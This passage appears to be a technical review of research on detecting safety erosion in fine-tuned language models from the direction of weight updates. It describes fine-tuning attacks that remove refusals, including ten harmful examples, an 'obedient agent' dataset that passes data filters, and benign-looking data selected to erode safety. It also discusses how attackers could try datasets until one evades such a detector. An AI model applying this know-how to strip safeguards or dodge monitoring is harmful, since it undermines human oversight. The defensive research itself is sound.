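# Detecting the loss of safety behavior during fine-tuning from the direction of weight updates

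## What fine-tuning does to safety behavior and what can be watched

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples so that it does a particular job better. A language model predicts the next piece of a text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the weights on a vast amount of general text, then train them again so that the model follows instructions and refuses some requests. A hospital, a software firm or a hobbyist can then fine-tune the model on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of their own. Each example pairs a request with the answer they want, and training adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable.

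Safety behavior is what developers train a model to do to avoid harm, mainly refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken this behavior because it changes the weights the behavior depends on. A measured decline in safety behavior is called safety erosion. It can follow harmful fine-tuning, where the new data include examples of compliance with harmful requests, or benign fine-tuning, where the data include no such examples.

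The usual way to detect a loss of safety behavior is to test the model on harmful requests after fine-tuning. A detector could instead monitor weight updates during training and raise an alarm when they move in directions that affect refusal, so that the run could be stopped before the model loses its safety behavior. Whether this can work depends on how the loss appears in the model's behavior and weights.

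### Measuring the loss

Every measure starts from a list of harmful prompts. The attack success rate is the share of prompts the model complies with, so 100 harmful answers to 500 prompts is a rate of 20%. The refusal rate is the share the model refuses. A harmfulness score rates how harmful each answer is. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) collected 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness score was the average grade, and their harmfulness rate was the share of answers graded 5. Later studies use this collection under the name HEx-PHI.

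A simpler method searches each answer for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless to them. Its results can therefore differ a lot from those of a model that grades the answers. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, on 100 explicitly harmful examples. Keyword matching gave an attack success rate of 95.3%, while a GPT-3.5 judge gave 65.8% when only the worst grade counted as a success.

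Researchers have to grade any detector against safety scores that include judge models' mistakes and vary with the random seed used in training. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained a Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, and it then answered harmful questions with single letters. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of those letters unsafe. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model fulfilled 73% or 82% of the harmful requests depending on the seed.

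### From ten harmful examples to ordinary data

In early work, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised the harmfulness rate of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%. The rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.0% with a hundred. The ten-example run on Llama took only five training steps, so a detector that needs fifty steps to give a stable reading could not have caught the change in time.

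Another set of ten examples contained nothing overtly harmful, but trained the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent and to begin its answers by agreeing. None of the data filters that Qi and colleagues tried flagged this set, but training on it raised harmfulness rates to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama. Benign data also raised the rates, but by less. One pass over Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. After training on Dolly, a similar collection, the rates were 23.9% and 12.1%.

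To find which harmless-looking examples weaken safety behavior, He and colleagues ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by their closeness to a few known harmful examples, as measured inside the model. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100. With Alpaca, the attack success rate reached 71.0%, compared with 13.0% for 100 random examples and 65.8% after fine-tuning on openly harmful data. With Dolly, the best selection gave 53.3%, compared with 8.2% for random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or math problems, which a person checking the data would have no reason to remove.

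Newer models have been no more robust to fine-tuning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as well as versions that had first received extra safety training. The table shows attack success rates on HEx-PHI, in percent. Full fine-tuning lets every weight change freely, while LoRA restricts how the weights can change.

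| Model | Before | 100 Alpaca, full | 5,000 Alpaca, full | 100 Dolly, full | 100 Alpaca, LoRA | 5,000 Alpaca, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 66.9 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| The same, plus 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 71.0 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| The same, plus about 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 64.5 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 73.6 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

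Extra safety training lowered the starting rate to zero but did little to keep it there during fine-tuning. The 100 examples were drawn at random, but examples chosen for low conflict with safety also did serious damage. The method of safety training didn't make much difference either. A Llama version trained on pairs of better and worse answers went from 0% to 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

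Not every customer should expect these rates, because full fine-tuning also damaged the models' general abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing earns about 25%, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Few people would use that last model. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples is a more realistic concern, since the model still scored 65.3% on MMLU and complied with 44.8% of the harmful prompts. Results also differ oddly between studies. Using 100 random Alpaca examples and the same batch size, learning rate and number of passes, Guo and colleagues measured 75.4%, while He and colleagues measured 13.0%. The studies used different models and judges, and it's hard to tell how much each contributed to the gap.

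Training settings explain some of the spread. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) lowered the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on Dolly from 15.96% to 4.62% by adjusting settings such as the learning rate and batch size. With 15,000 examples from ORCA, another general instruction set, the rate was 0%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that their two models with 8 billion weights were about as harmful after LoRA training as before. Fine-tuning commonly erodes safety behavior, but not always, so a detector that flagged every run would often be wrong.

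Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time. Such models typically still refuse explicit harmful requests, so this failure differs from the loss of refusal.

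### Directions in weight space

Training reduces a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the wanted answers a low probability. The gradient is the slope of the loss on one batch of examples, with one entry for each weight. In a model with only two weights, a gradient of (3, −1) means that raising the first weight slightly increases the loss three times as fast as lowering the second by the same amount. The simplest optimizer steps against the gradient, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the update is (−0.03, 0.01). Common optimizers such as AdamW rescale the entries and mix in earlier gradients, so their updates point in a somewhat different direction. If the next update is (−0.02, −0.03), the drift since the start is the sum of the two updates, (−0.05, −0.02).

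The same arithmetic explains how training on a cookery example can affect an answer about explosives. To a first approximation, one step on example A lowers the loss on example B by the learning rate times the inner product of their gradients (the sum of the products of matching entries). If A's gradient is (3, −1) and B's is (2, 2), the inner product is 6 − 2 = 4, so a step on A with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss on B by about 0.04. If B is a harmful answer, the step makes it more probable, even though B was not in the training data.

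A real model's weights are stored in a few hundred matrices, and each matrix W has its own drift ΔW. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves W frozen and learns a change of the form BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 1), the product has the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). When B has only one column, every row of the product is a multiple of A, whatever the training data. The number of columns in B is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 16 means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA's low rank always confines the drift to a few directions, so finding it there is not evidence about safety.

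Singular value decomposition finds the main directions of any matrix by splitting it into a sum of simple patterns, each with an input direction and an output direction (the singular vectors) and a strength (the singular value). For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) splits into a pattern of strength 3 along (1, 1) and a pattern of strength 1 along (1, −1). The sum of the squared entries, 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, equals the sum of the squared strengths, 9 + 1, so the direction (1, 1) accounts for 90% of the total. Each pattern involves all four weights. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) uses a matrix of the same size to make the point that safety-relevant information may be spread over all four entries and still be concentrated in a few directions once the coordinates change.

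A subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. In a room, the directions "east" and "north" span the floor. Projecting a vector onto a subspace keeps the part that lies inside it and drops the rest, so (3, 4, 12) projects onto the floor as (3, 4, 0). Principal angles measure how far two subspaces are from coinciding. Two planes have two principal angles, and both are 0 when the planes are the same. For the floor and a ramp that rises at 30 degrees, one angle is 0 because they share a horizontal line, and the other is 30 degrees.

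A safety subspace is a small set of directions, which researchers estimate from a model after its safety training, along which they expect movement to change safety behavior. With P for the projection onto it, the share of a drift that lies inside is

energy fraction = ||P ΔW||² / ||ΔW||²,

where the double bars stand for size. For the vector (3, 4, 12) and the floor, this is 25/169, or about 15%.

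That 15% has to be compared with what chance would give. The squared coordinates of a vector add up to its squared length, and in a random vector they are all equal on average, so each of d coordinates contributes 1/d of the total on average and k directions contribute k/d. For the floor of a room, that is two thirds, so 15% is far below chance. For 20 directions out of 4,096, it is about 0.5%, and a single random vector will typically land within about 0.15 percentage points of that. A reading of 5% would be ten times the chance level and very unlikely for a random direction. It would not show how far the weights had moved, because a small drift and a large one can have the same energy fraction.

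The chance level also explains why benign fine-tuning once looked safe in theory. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lays out the argument that if refusal depends on a small subspace among billions of dimensions, an update unrelated to safety should miss that subspace almost entirely. The damage rates above contradict this conclusion, so one of the premises must be false. Real updates may not behave like random ones, or refusal may depend on more than a small subspace.

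### What a detector needs

Some customers fine-tune a model for an ordinary task and don't know that it refuses less afterward. Fraser and colleagues suspect that most well-intentioned developers are unaware of this. Other customers fine-tune a model to remove its refusals. An attacker who has a copy of the weights can train the model without a monitor, so a detector helps against attackers mainly when a company trains the model on data that customers upload. The company then controls the training procedure and can see every gradient, while the attacker controls only the examples.

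For either customer, a detector of update directions depends on three conditions. First, the loss of safety behavior must be concentrated in few directions. If it were spread over thousands of the 4,096, the overlap expected by chance would be so high that a dangerous update would barely stand out. Second, those directions must be specific to safety, or fine-tuning on French verbs could trigger the detector as readily as fine-tuning on bomb recipes. Third, any update that removes safety behavior must move along those directions, or the model could stop refusing without triggering the detector. For accidental erosion, the third condition need only hold for the kinds of data people really use, but for attacks it must hold for every dataset an attacker might find, because an attacker can keep trying datasets until one evades detection.

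## How safety-related directions are estimated and how concentrated they are

A detector that relies on the direction of weight updates needs reference directions to compare the updates with. Researchers have estimated these from the difference between two versions of a model, gradients on refusals, the Fisher information matrix, and copies of the model trained to be dangerous or safe. Most of these studies report that a few directions account for most of the quantity they measured, but that quantity and its usefulness to a detector vary by method.

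### Early evidence of concentration

Two studies from 2024 made the idea of a safety subspace plausible. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) removed about 3% of a model's weights, chosen for their importance to safety, and its refusals collapsed. Removing a random 3% had almost no effect. Removing low-rank parts of the weight matrices also broke safety, and the model kept its general abilities. But in a model with 7 billion weights, 3% is 210 million weights. Fine-tuning also doesn't delete weights, so it may damage refusal in some other way.

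Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied what safety training adds to a model. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with some text to perform it on. Some combinations counted as unsafe, much as "design" is harmless with "cycle" but harmful with "bomb". Safety training taught the model to answer the unsafe combinations with a blank. The researchers then computed the singular vectors of the change that safety training made to a layer's weights.

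The top input directions of this difference responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. Its output directions were nearly orthogonal to those the layer had used before safety training. Safety training had therefore added a small, specialized change. Amplifying that change made the model more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal). Several results also held for Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B on 500 ordinary-language instructions.

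### The difference between the aligned and base weights

The simplest way to build a safety subspace is to subtract the weights of a base model from those of the aligned model that safety training made from it, which gives ΔW_align = W_aligned − W_base for each matrix. Singular value decomposition ranks the patterns in this difference, and the output directions of the top k patterns span the subspace.

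Suppose the difference for a 3 by 3 matrix has the rows (4, 1, 0), (4, −1, 0) and (2, 0, 0). The first column, (4, 4, 2), has length 6, and the second, (1, −1, 0), has length about 1.4. The two columns are at right angles, so each gives a separate output direction. Scaling the first to length 1 gives the leading direction, u = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). This direction accounts for 36 of the matrix's total squared size of 38, or 95%.

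Suppose update A to this matrix has three identical rows, (0, 0, 1), so its only nonzero column is (1, 1, 1). That column's inner product with u is 5/3, so the energy fraction is (25/9)/3, or 93%. Update B has the rows (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Its only nonzero column, (1, −1, 1), has an inner product of 1/3 with u, so the energy fraction is 3.7%. The fraction expected by chance is 33%, so A looks dangerous and B looks harmless.

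But update A only changes how the matrix responds to its third input, and safety training did not change that response. If we compare all nine entries of A with all nine entries of the difference, the inner product is zero. So the result for the same update can be 93% if we compare output directions and 0% if we compare whole matrices.

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to versions of Llama-2-7B that they had aligned themselves using human choices between pairs of answers. To find how many patterns are needed for refusal, they started from the base weights, added back only the top k patterns of each matrix, and tested the model on 100 harmful prompts. With six patterns per matrix, the version aligned on 65,600 examples complied about as rarely as the fully aligned model. Three were enough for the other models they tried. The test measured only harmfulness, so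 a model that answered every prompt with nonsense would also have passed.

Six patterns sounds like extreme concentration, but they make up only a small part of the weight difference. Perin and colleagues measure concentration with

R_align = ||P ΔW_align|| / ||ΔW_align||,

which is the square root of the energy fraction. For k = 10 their values lie between 0.39 and 0.47, so the top ten output directions hold roughly 15% to 22% of the energy. That is well above the 1% or so that the top ten directions of a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would hold. The top 2,000 hold about 93%, but in a random matrix they would already hold nearly 90%. Most of the difference is therefore spread widely, and the part that restores refusal is a small share of it.

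The same paper measures the effect of fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. It computes R_ft the same way as R_align, but first adds the fine-tuning drift to the alignment difference. The last two columns show R_ft divided by R_align.

| Alignment examples | Attack success rate after math training | R_align, k = 10 | R_ft, k = 10 | Ratio, k = 10 | Ratio, k = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
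| 22,500 | 53% | 0.431 | 0.170 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| 32,800 | 32% | 0.406 | 0.182 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 45,000 | 36% | 0.471 | 0.219 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 65,600 | 15% | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

The ratio is below 1 in every case, and models with higher ratios tended to stay safer. Perin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning erodes the safety subspace. But drift unrelated to safety would also lower the ratio, because it increases the total change while adding very little inside the subspace.

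If the drift in the last row's model were completely random and its squared size were 2.3 times that of the alignment difference, R_ft for a matrix with 4,096 output dimensions would be about 0.22, 0.36, 0.53 and 0.79 at k = 10, 100, 500 and 2,000. The ratio of 2.3 was chosen to match the value at k = 10. The measured averages are 0.218, 0.369, 0.531 and 0.757. Random drift reproduces these averages almost exactly, so they are not evidence that math training moved against the safety directions in particular. The link with attack success could have a similar cause if more alignment data produced a larger alignment difference, which the same drift would dilute less. The attack rates are also uncertain, since the paper gives 33%, 47% and 53% in different places for the 22,500-example model after math training.

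Changing the weights gives better evidence. LoX, the paper's method, adds a further 1.25 times the top six patterns to the aligned model before fine-tuning. This lowered the attack success rate from 52% to 7% after training on Dolly, and from 63% to 9% after training on 100 harmful examples. After training on the ten "obedient agent" examples, the rate was 84% without LoX. Adding one further copy of the top 100 patterns lowered it to 7%, but adding one further copy of the entire difference gave a rate of 85%. So the leading patterns contribute more to robust refusal than the rest.

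The benefit was uneven, however. For the version aligned on 22,500 examples, the obedient-agent attack succeeded more often with the method (81%) than without it (69%). Three runs of the same attack on the strongest version, with six patterns, had success rates of 12%, 38% and 77%. Even before fine-tuning, the method also lowered that model's helpfulness score from 2.08 to 1.79 out of 5 and reduced some of its refusals to the word "No".

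Safe LoRA, an earlier defense, also uses the base and aligned weights. As Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe it, the method projects a finished LoRA update onto the safety subspace when the original and projected versions differ too much. It needs no data or training, but a user who has only the aligned model can't apply it. The difference between a base model and a chat model also includes whatever the model learned about format, tone and following instructions, as well as safety.

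### The gradient of a refusal

Another approach uses the gradient of the loss on the refusal that the model should give to a harmful request. One backward pass computes this gradient as a matrix for each weight matrix, and singular value decomposition finds the leading directions in each. This approach does not need a base model.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, measured how much of this gradient's energy lies in the top k patterns of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights:

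| k | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top 20 patterns hold 92% of the energy, whereas in a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix they would hold about 2%. The table gives one figure per model, but a plot for Llama-2-7B-Chat shows the same steep fall across its layers, in both the attention and feed-forward matrices.

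Part of this concentration comes from the way gradients work. For a single token (a word or piece of a word), the gradient of a weight matrix is the error signal at the matrix's output (a column) multiplied by the input it received (a row). Springer and colleagues use this fact in a proof about low-rank gradients. The gradient of a whole exchange is the sum over its tokens, so a 40-token exchange can't produce more than 40 independent directions, whether or not it concerns safety. Refusals are short, and a 400-token math solution may have a broader gradient simply because it is longer. A fair comparison between safety gradients and other gradients therefore has to use exchanges of the same length.

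The figures in the table can't come from the exact gradient of one short exchange, because they still rise between k = 100 and k = 1,000. Either a batch of many examples or rounding errors would explain the rise. If the gradient came from a batch, the result is more impressive, because the limit on the number of patterns would be much higher.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the gradients of single refusals with the average gradient over 256 refusals. The overlap between their output directions ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 means that one set of directions contains the other. Two random sets of 20 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 0.005. A single refusal therefore gives much the same directions as the average over 256, although those 256 refusals came from one model and probably repeat a lot of wording.

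In a related paper with the same lead author, *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, while gradients for useful tasks spread over many more directions, and that the two kinds often point against each other. Their defense removes the part of each task gradient that conflicts with the safety gradients during fine-tuning. They estimate the main safety direction from a single example.

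### The Fisher information matrix

If a model already refuses confidently, the gradient of its refusal loss is close to zero, and the gradient's direction poorly predicts what a larger weight change would do. The Fisher information matrix instead describes how quickly the model's answers change as the weights move away from their current values.

To compute it, one takes the gradient g of the log-probability of an answer, multiplies it by itself to form the matrix g gᵀ, and averages over many answers. For a small drift Δθ, the change in the model's output probabilities is approximately

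½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

If F has an eigenvalue of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, moving the weights by 0.1 changes the outputs by 0.5 in the first direction and 0.005 in the second. When F is computed from answers to prompts that test safety, the safety subspace is the span of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

The average gradient and the Fisher matrix can give different directions. If two refusals have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), their average is zero, so it gives no direction. The Fisher matrix still has its leading eigenvector along (1, 0), because moving either way along that axis makes one of the refusals less likely.

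The full Fisher matrix is too large to store. One 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million weights, so its Fisher matrix would have about 280 trillion entries. Springer and colleagues therefore treated each weight matrix separately and compressed its gradient to 4,096 numbers, each the sum of all the gradient's entries with random signs. They computed these gradients for 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of answers that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. In every type of weight matrix, the eigenvalues fell steeply after the first few, and the curves looked much the same across layers. They plotted these results but did not report what share of the total the first ten or twenty eigenvectors hold.

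However, a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the other 3,996 had to be zero. Only the steep fall within the first 100 is a real finding. Compression also raises the overlap expected by chance. A hundred directions would capture about 0.0006% of a random update with 16.8 million entries, but about 2.4% of one with 4,096. Because the eigenvectors describe compressed gradients, the detector has to compress each update with the same random signs before comparing it with them.

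### Copies trained to be dangerous or safe

The last approach makes the direction by training. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a chat model on 3,000 harmful examples, using LoRA with rank 8. They subtracted the original weights from the trained weights to get a "danger" vector. They made two danger vectors, from different collections of harmful examples, and one "safety" vector, by training another copy to prefer safe answers over harmful ones. A drift's projection on a vector is its inner product with that vector scaled to length 1.

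The researchers tested these directions by moving the original model along each vector and measuring the safety of its answers, a check that the other directions often lack. Moving along either danger vector made Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat less safe, and moving farther reduced safety more. The safety vector made the first two models safer. It didn't consistently improve Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was already so cautious that the extra training had little to add, and its effect was predictable only for movements up to about 0.6 times the vector's length.

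Training the copies takes far more work than computing a gradient, and it requires a set of harmful answers that a company may not want to keep. The company also has to decide in advance which kind of unsafe behavior to train into the copies. The resulting danger vector describes only one way a model can become unsafe, and fine-tuning on a customer's data may make the model unsafe in a different way.

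### Different meanings of "low-rank"

Each method requires different materials and returns a different kind of object:

| Method | Required materials | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | Base and aligned weights, no data | One decomposition per matrix | A few output directions per matrix |
| Refusal gradient | Aligned weights, one or more refusals | One backward pass per example, one decomposition per matrix | A few patterns per matrix |
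| Fisher matrix | Aligned weights, about 100 safe answers | A separate gradient for each answer, then compression | Up to 100 directions in a compressed space |
| Trained copies | Aligned weights, thousands of harmful examples or preference pairs | Several training runs | One long vector for each copy |

"Low-rank" means something different in each row. For the weight difference, it means that three to six patterns restore refusal, even though they hold a small share of the energy. For the refusal gradient, it means that a few patterns hold nearly all the energy. The number of tokens already limits the rank of that gradient matrix. The danger and safety vectors have rank 8 or less in each matrix only because the researchers chose that rank for LoRA.

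A Fisher matrix can span many directions even when its rank is low relative to its size. Springer and colleagues prove that if the error signals of a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix lie in r directions, the rank of its Fisher matrix is at most 4,096 times r. With r = 20, that limit is 81,920 directions, which is only 0.5% of the 16.8 million dimensions but far more than anyone has estimated from 100 answers.

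Some papers use the term "safety subspace" differently. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) splits the model's existing weights, rather than a change in them, into components that matter for safety and components that don't. It freezes the first group and initializes LoRA from the least important of the second. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) derives its subspace from the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless inputs. It takes the main directions in which the activity differs between the two, after multiplying the average difference by five so that it dominates the result. Using such a direction in a detector of weight updates requires first working out which weight changes affect it.

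The methods may find different directions in the same model. Even the danger and safety vectors are not opposites. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the drift moved steadily along both danger vectors, while its projection on the safety vector stayed near zero. A detector that used only the safety vector would have missed the change. Principal angles could measure how closely the subspaces from different methods agree, if the comparison uses the same model and the same side of each matrix.

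### Restoring refusal and losing it

The refusal gradient has the strongest experimental support for restoring safety. Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5%. They then trained it for ten passes on one example, a question about bypassing security checks paired with a one-line refusal, and the rate fell to 0%. The same treatment lowered Mistral's rate from 98.5% to 16.4% and Qwen's from 98.8% to 10.0%, both slightly below the models' rates before the harmful fine-tuning. In a related test, a change limited to the top 20 patterns of the refusal gradient restored safety.

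The repair's effect depended on the choice of example. In tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat after harmful training, a general refusal lowered the rate from 95.2% to 0%, while a refusal about malware lowered it to 16.4%. The repaired models lost little of what they had learned. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on a mixture of database queries and harmful examples, scored 97.3 on the query task before the repair and 97.1 after it.

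These results show that a small movement in the right direction can restore refusal, but not that refusal was lost through movement in the opposite direction. The gradient is the direction that raises the probability of refusal fastest. Many other directions also change that probability, and there is no reason to expect training on other data to follow the steepest one.

To a first approximation that holds for very small steps, a drift makes a refusal less probable only if it has a component along the gradient of that refusal's loss. But that component can be a tiny part of the drift. For example, a drift of length 10 with a component of 0.5 along the gradient damages refusal more than a drift of length 1 with a component of 0.3, yet its energy fraction is 0.25%, compared with 9% for the shorter drift. A detector that uses only energy fractions would wrongly rank the shorter drift as more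 damaging.

The Fisher matrix comes closer to describing how safety is lost, because it gives an upper bound on the damage from weight changes outside the subspace. If the largest eigenvalue outside the subspace is λ, a small drift of length L entirely outside it changes the outputs by at most ½λL². A company could then calculate how far the weights can safely move without triggering the detector. The bound holds only near the starting weights, because the directions change during training. It also requires a reliable value for λ. An estimate of the matrix from 100 answers can't provide that value for a subspace of 100 directions, because it sets every eigenvalue after the hundredth to zero.

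## Whether these directions are specific to safety

A direction in weight space that can restore refusal is still useless for detecting the loss of safety behavior if training on school math moves the weights along it as much as training on harmful answers does. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five open models: Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. They concluded that the supposed safety directions are directions of learning in general.

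Their first candidate for a safety subspace was the set of leading output directions in the difference between aligned and base weights. Because that difference also includes general skills, they built a second candidate by "safety tuning". They trained base models only on the safe answers in BeaverTails, then decomposed the resulting weight change.

They then fine-tuned all the weights of the aligned and safety-tuned models on three kinds of data. The useful data were 20,000 math problems from MetaMathQA, the harmful data were 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails, and the contaminated data were 80% math and 20% harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini graded the models' answers to harmful prompts from 1 to 5, and accuracy on GSM8K measured their math ability.

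### Keeping only part of the drift

In the first experiment, the researchers kept only the part of each finished drift inside the top 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 99% of the alignment directions and added it to the aligned model. They also ran two controls with the same number of directions, either picked at random from all the singular vectors of the alignment difference ("random-K") or taken from a matrix of random numbers ("random").

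The energy fraction rose linearly with the number of directions and was about the same for the top directions and both controls. The top quarter of the directions therefore held about a quarter of the energy, as expected by chance, whether the training data were math or harmful answers. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which purely random drift reproduced the figures Perin and colleagues measured after math training.

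The effect on behavior did depend on which directions the researchers kept. Each cell below gives math accuracy (%) after math training, followed by harmfulness after harmful training. With their full drift, Qwen-2.5 1.5B went from 47% to 61% in accuracy and from 1.55 to 2.09 in harmfulness, and Llama-3.2 1B went from 13% to 36% and from 2.80 to 4.07.

| Model | Directions kept | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
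|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Top | 50 / 1.62 | 53 / 1.80 | 55 / 1.92 | 57 / 1.90 | 58 / 1.97 |
| | Random-K | 49 / 1.55 | 50 / 1.66 | 53 / 1.78 | 56 / 1.92 | 58 / 2.00 |
| | Random | 49 / 1.56 | 50 / 1.65 | 53 / 1.74 | 53 / 1.83 | 56 / 1.95 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Top | 14 / 2.89 | 21 / 3.29 | 25 / 3.51 | 30 / 3.66 | 34 / 3.84 |
| | Random-K | 13 / 2.83 | 16 / 3.11 | 23 / 3.37 | 29 / 3.55 | 34 / 3.84 |
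| | Random | 13 / 2.81 | 17 / 3.05 | 22 / 3.34 | 29 / 3.56 | 34 / 3.83 |

In Qwen, the top quarter of the directions produced 43% of the math gain and 46% of the rise in harmfulness, while a random quarter produced about 20% of each. In Llama, the corresponding figures were 35% and 39% for the top quarter, and between 13% and 24% for a random quarter. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that weight changes along the top directions have an unusually large effect on behavior of any kind.

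The larger models fit this account less well. In Llama-2 7B, the top quarter accounted for 36% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for a random quarter, and 40% of the math gain, compared with 30%. In Qwen-2.5 7B, it accounted for 32% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 12% to 17% for a random quarter, and none of the math gain. The math gains in these two models were only 7 to 10 percentage points, and sampling error on GSM8K is about one point, so the results are too noisy to show whether the directions favor harm or affect math and harm similarly.

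The 99% column also has a problem. Dropping 1% of the directions should remove about 1% of the effect, but it removed between 9% and 36%. Rounding may be the reason. The researchers loaded the models in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a training step of 0.00001, their learning rate, would leave the weight unchanged. If the weights stayed in this format during training, mostly the smallest ones would have moved, which would spread the drift's energy over many directions regardless of the data. This may partly explain the even energy fractions.

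### Removing the directions from a contaminated run

The second experiment tested whether a company could remove the harm from a contaminated run. Contaminated training raised Qwen-2.5 1.5B's math score to 60% and its harmfulness score to 2.16. For Llama-3.2 1B, the scores rose to 37% and 3.60. If the harm came from drift along the top alignment directions, subtracting that drift would remove the harm and preserve the math gains.

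Instead, math accuracy and harmfulness fell together as the researchers removed more directions. Removing the top directions reduced math accuracy more than removing random ones, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate either way. The caption of the accompanying table describes the fraction as the share of directions kept, which fits the values, since they rise with the fraction. On that reading, keeping the top quarter gives Llama 20% math accuracy against 16% for both controls, with a harmfulness of 2.90 in all three cases. Qwen reaches 53% against 52% and 50%, with a harmfulness of 1.65 against 1.62 and 1.64. With half the directions kept, however, Qwen's math accuracy is no better than the controls' (52% against 53% and 52%), and its harmfulness is higher (1.79 against 1.63 and 1.68).

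Ponkshe and colleagues checked that the models hadn't degraded overall. MMLU scores for the two smaller Qwen models stayed within about a point across all projections, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts. Applying the projection to one layer at a time, in ten layers of Qwen-2.5 1.5B, didn't separate safety from learning either.

Dividing the model more finely than by layer might separate safety from general ability. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai et al., 2026) studies the opposite problem, the loss of general ability during safety training, and traces most of the loss to a small group of attention heads, the parallel units inside each attention layer. Leaving those heads out of the training reduced the loss without making the model less safe. A test of whole layers would average over such differences between heads.

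### Overlap between pairs of updates

Even if the alignment difference is a poor guide, some other set of directions might be specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues reasoned that such directions should show up wherever two updates both affect safety, so their third experiment compared updates with one another. For this they used mode subspace overlap. It takes the leading output directions of each update, as many as are needed to hold a chosen share of its energy, and computes

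MSO = ||Q₁ᵀQ₂||² / min(k₁, k₂),

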